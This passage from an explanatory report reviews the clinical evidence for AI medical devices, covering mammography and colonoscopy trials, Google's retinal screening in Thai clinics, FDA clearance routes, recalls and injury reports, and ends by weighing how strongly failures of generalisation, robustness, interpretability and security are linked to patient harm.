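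The sensitivity figures count interval cancers as missed. Most of the increase in sensitivity came from extra detections. Even with as many interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of about 78%. AI support found about one more cancer for every 700 women screened, but a woman benefits only if early treatment improves her outcome. Some of these tumours might have grown too slowly ever to cause symptoms. Lund University describes most of the extra cancers as small and invasive, with no spread to the lymph nodes. Doctors generally want to find such cancers early. The published results do not compare deaths from breast cancer.

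### Mixed results in colonoscopy

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, names breast screening and colonoscopy as the two uses with the strongest evidence of benefit. In colonoscopy, the software marks possible polyps on the live video. In *Real-time automatic detection system increases colonoscopic polyp and adenoma detection rates*, Wang, Berzin and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,058 patients in China to colonoscopy with or without such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 29.1% of patients with the system and 20.3% without it. Most of the additional adenomas were tiny, and the number of larger ones did not differ significantly between the groups.

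A larger trial in Spain had a less favourable result. Mangas-Sanjuan, de-Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias*, studied 3,213 people whose stool tests had shown traces of blood. Doctors found advanced growths, the kind most likely to become cancer, in 34.8% of patients when they used the software and 34.6% when they did not. The software helped them find more growths of 5 mm or less.

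The Spanish result could have occurred even if the network recognised polyps well, because experienced doctors may already have seen nearly all the large growths, leaving little for the software to add. A network's benefit therefore depends on who uses it as well as on its accuracy, so a test on stored images cannot measure that benefit.

### What a trial leaves open

A trial can justify using a network that nobody can explain, because it compares the results of the whole procedure, including how doctors respond to the software. If Transpara had relied on a shortcut that made it miss many cancers, more women in the AI group would have developed interval cancers, whether or not anyone had identified the shortcut. London wants hospitals to put this kind of evidence ahead of explanations.

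The Swedish trial supports using AI when a radiologist still reads every mammogram, but not letting software dismiss mammograms by itself. The trial was also too small to detect a rare fault. If the network caused one additional missed cancer per 10,000 women, the AI group would have had about five more interval cancers, too few to distinguish from chance.

Other countries need their own evidence, and some already have it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites a study in South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without a significant change in the number called back for more tests. The result is encouraging, but the study was not randomised and tested a different way of working.

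Software also changes after a trial. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, the share of these cancers seen by only one radiologist would have fallen from 12.9% to 6.5%. This update appears to be an improvement, but a hospital that installs it is using software the trial did not test, and another update could make the scores worse.

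Nor does the Swedish trial show how the system would perform under attack, since as far as anyone knows, nobody tampered with the mammograms.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A network can also disappoint in practice without giving wrong answers. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied Google's eye-screening system in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. The network could assess a picture within minutes and had performed about as well as specialists in earlier tests.

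In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 pictures because their quality was too poor. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and nurses had little time to retake pictures. The original procedure was to refer patients with rejected pictures to a specialist, which could mean taking a day off work to travel to another clinic. Some nurses were frustrated because they could see that parts of a rejected picture were readable. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

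This is the abstention problem described earlier. The rejections protected patients from unreliable answers, but also denied many of them the quick result the system was meant to provide. Poor image quality and workflow problems unrelated to the network both limited the system's use. The team later had specialists review rejected images before sending patients elsewhere. The study relied on observation and interviews, and did not measure whether anyone lost sight because of a delay.

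### The evidence behind authorised devices

Few AI-based medical devices have been tested in a trial like the Swedish one. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 on the US Food and Drug Administration's list in September 2026. Not all of them use deep learning, since the list goes back to 1995.

Most reached the market by a route called 510(k). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a manufacturer using this route must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance testing, but the manufacturer doesn't usually have to show that patients do better.

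*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for half of the devices it examined. For another quarter, the documents stated that nobody had done one. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found randomised trials for only six of 691 devices cleared by 2023. The documents gave the location of the study sites for only 18.4% of devices, so a hospital would often not know whether the test patients resembled its own.

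*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The paper classes diagnostic accuracy as an indirect outcome, although a more accurate diagnosis can help a patient. The true number of trials is probably higher, because the search relied mainly on links in the FDA's summaries, which can miss trials that independent researchers start after a device is on sale. Even with several times as many trials, though, most devices would have none.

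### Recalls

A recall means that a manufacturer or regulator found a fault serious enough to correct, but it does not necessarily mean that anyone was hurt. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors. A network that generalised poorly could produce such errors, but so could a faulty sensor or a programming mistake, and the study does not separate these causes.

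Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, which fits the idea that testing catches faults before they reach patients. But Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which covered 903 devices, 43 of them recalled. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 7.8% for devices with no clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjustment for other features, a typical radiology device had an estimated 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

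Hardware explains part of the difference. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with equipment, and some had electrical or mechanical problems. The most frequently reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use a device in settings unlike those it was designed for. That would be a failure of generalisation, but they did not test this.

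*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* compared the recorded causes of AI device recalls with those of other device recalls. The seven most common causes accounted for similar shares of recalls in each group, though their order differed somewhat. Many recalls of AI devices may therefore reflect the same design and manufacturing mistakes as recalls of other devices.

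### Reports of injuries and malfunctions

The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, says the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunction or injury in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021. It has received at least 100 since, describing at least ten injured people. Two patients had strokes after damage to an artery and are suing.

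Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused the injuries. The increase in reports does not prove that they did, because the number of operations may also have grown. The company describes the AI features as recognising anatomy and planning a path, whereas most of the reported errors concern the position of instruments, so another part of the system might have been responsible.

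Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 earlier reports. Two products accounted for 594 of them. One identifies microbes by comparing a sample with known profiles, and the other is a blood-glucose monitor, so these reports provide little evidence about deep networks. According to both reports classed as deaths, the device was not to blame.

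The table shows what investigators or companies established about some of these failures.

| Reported failure | Weakness that might explain it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| TruDi gave surgeons wrong instrument positions | Generalisation or robustness | Only suspected; the role of AI is disputed |
| Sonio Detect, an ultrasound program, mislabelled parts of a fetus | Generalisation or robustness | Only suspected; the report mentions no injury, and the owner says it indicates no safety issue |
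| Medtronic heart monitors missed abnormal rhythms in 16 reports | Generalisation or robustness | Only suspected; the company confirmed one miss and no harm |
| A laboratory system misidentified microbes | Generalisation | Partly supported; gaps in its reference profiles appear to explain many errors, but their effect on patients is unclear |
| HeartFlow's analysis missed a patient's heart disease | None of the four | The company attributed the error to a human analyst |
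| Google's system rejected retinal pictures in Thailand | Robustness | Poor image quality limited its use; nobody measured harm to health |

### Why reports miss these failures

The FDA's reporting system was built for faults in individual devices, such as a broken implant. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. A wrong prediction may not count as a malfunction. Babic and colleagues describe a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. This is expected for one in five patients given that estimate. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its estimates are clearly wrong, which no single case would reveal.

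The same is true of a gradual loss of sensitivity. In the earlier example, the network missed 10 of 50 patients with pneumonia. If a new scanner raised the number of misses to 15, nobody could tell which five patients the change had harmed, and each miss would look like one of the errors doctors already expected.

All 943 reports also lacked the location of the event, so an analyst could not tell whether a device's errors were concentrated in one hospital, as they might be after a distribution shift. The reporting form has no category for such a shift, or for a network that gives very different answers for similar patients. Doctors who find a program unhelpful may ignore it without telling the manufacturer.

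Even adverse events that clearly qualify for reporting can be missing from the records. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes research on medical devices in general that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. Some companies had sent the FDA incomplete, inaccurate or late information. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe. A high number is also weak evidence of danger unless we know how often doctors use the device.

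### What the FDA asks for now

The FDA's rules are firmer about what happens before a device goes on sale than about how well it works afterwards. For most AI devices, the main test is still equivalence to an older product. According to the Congressional Research Service, a manufacturer can also submit a plan for future software changes and how it will check them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025. The plans make it easier to correct a model that performs poorly on new patients, but how much they help depends on how thoroughly the manufacturer tests each update.

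Security requirements have a more explicit legal basis. Makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet must design them to be reasonably secure and submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. The FDA updated its guidance on these requirements in February 2026. The requirements cover cybersecurity in general, so meeting them does not by itself show that a neural network can withstand adversarial images.

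Monitoring is less settled. All manufacturers must report adverse events, but in September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. Congress has since told the agency to assess whether it needs new powers to do this. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in an FDA unit that helped assess these devices left after government cuts in early 2025. The health department says the agency applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting.

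As of September 2026, no authorised device used generative AI. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper that considers benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation before such a device reaches patients, then monitoring in proportion to its risk. These are proposals, not requirements. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

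### How strong is the link to harm?

Poor generalisation has the strongest link to harm. Researchers have repeatedly measured losses of accuracy at new hospitals, and a missed diagnosis can delay treatment, so harm is likely, but its size is unknown. Epic's first sepsis model, which was not a deep network, missed 67% of patients with sepsis in the test that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite. That figure does not show how many patients became sicker as a result, because doctors may have recognised sepsis without the warning.

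The Thai study provides direct evidence that poor robustness caused patients extra journeys and delays. Laboratory tests show that blur and noise can also cause wrong answers, but the recall and injury studies do not link any particular injury to such a disturbance.

Poor interpretability can harm patients only indirectly, by leaving a dangerous error in place for longer, because a network that nobody can interpret does no harm if its answers are right. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that clinicians fail to catch such errors, but it used written cases. The Swedish trial shows that radiologists can benefit from a network without a full explanation of its scores.

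Attacks on medical networks have the weakest link to measured harm, because the evidence for them comes from experiments. The recall studies could easily miss an attack, since their broad categories do not distinguish attacks from other software faults. If someone altered a scan to hide a tumour, the case would probably be recorded as an ordinary missed cancer, if it were recorded at all.
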